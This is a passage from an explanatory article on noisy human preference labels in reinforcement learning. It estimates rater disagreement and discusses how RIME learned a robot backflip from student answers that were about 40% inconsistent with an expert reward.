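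Researchers can separate such disagreement from noise by repeating some pairs and showing the same pairs to several people. If each person gives their usual answer 90% of the time, they will agree with themselves on 82% of repeated pairs. Two people will also agree on 82% of the pairs where their usual answers match, but on only 18% of the pairs where their usual answers differ. If they agree on 70% of pairs overall, their usual answers differ on about 19% of them. This figure is rough because it assumes that all pairs are equally difficult, as did the earlier conversion from self-consistency to error rates.

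### A backflip from answers that were 40% wrong

Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME with five students who had no background in robotics. The researchers told them only that the one-legged hopping robot should learn to do backflips. The students gave 100 answers, ten per session. Nearly 40% of the answers disagreed with a reward function experts had written by hand. The robot still learned to do several backflips in a row, and RIME did significantly better than PEBBLE. Christiano and colleagues had used 900 of their own comparisons to teach the same robot to do backflips.

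With 100 answers, a measured error rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the true rate could be as low as 30% or close to 50%, which would be pure guessing. If 40% of the answers were flipped at random, each answer would carry at most 0.03 bits of information, and all 100 together would carry about 3 bits, enough to choose among eight possibilities. The robot had practiced varied movements before it saw any answers, but 3 bits still seems like very little information for learning a backflip.

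Much of the disagreement was probably not random. The students' idea of a good backflip may have differed from the experts' formula. Early in training, neither clip may have looked anything like a backflip, so the students could only guess. If they guessed on 80% of the pairs and were right on the rest, they would also have been wrong 40% of the time, but their answers would have carried up to 20 bits in total.

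The 40% figure does not show which of these explanations is correct. Cheng and colleagues list the difference between human noise and B-Pref's models as a limitation of their work, and call for simulated users whose errors are more like people's.
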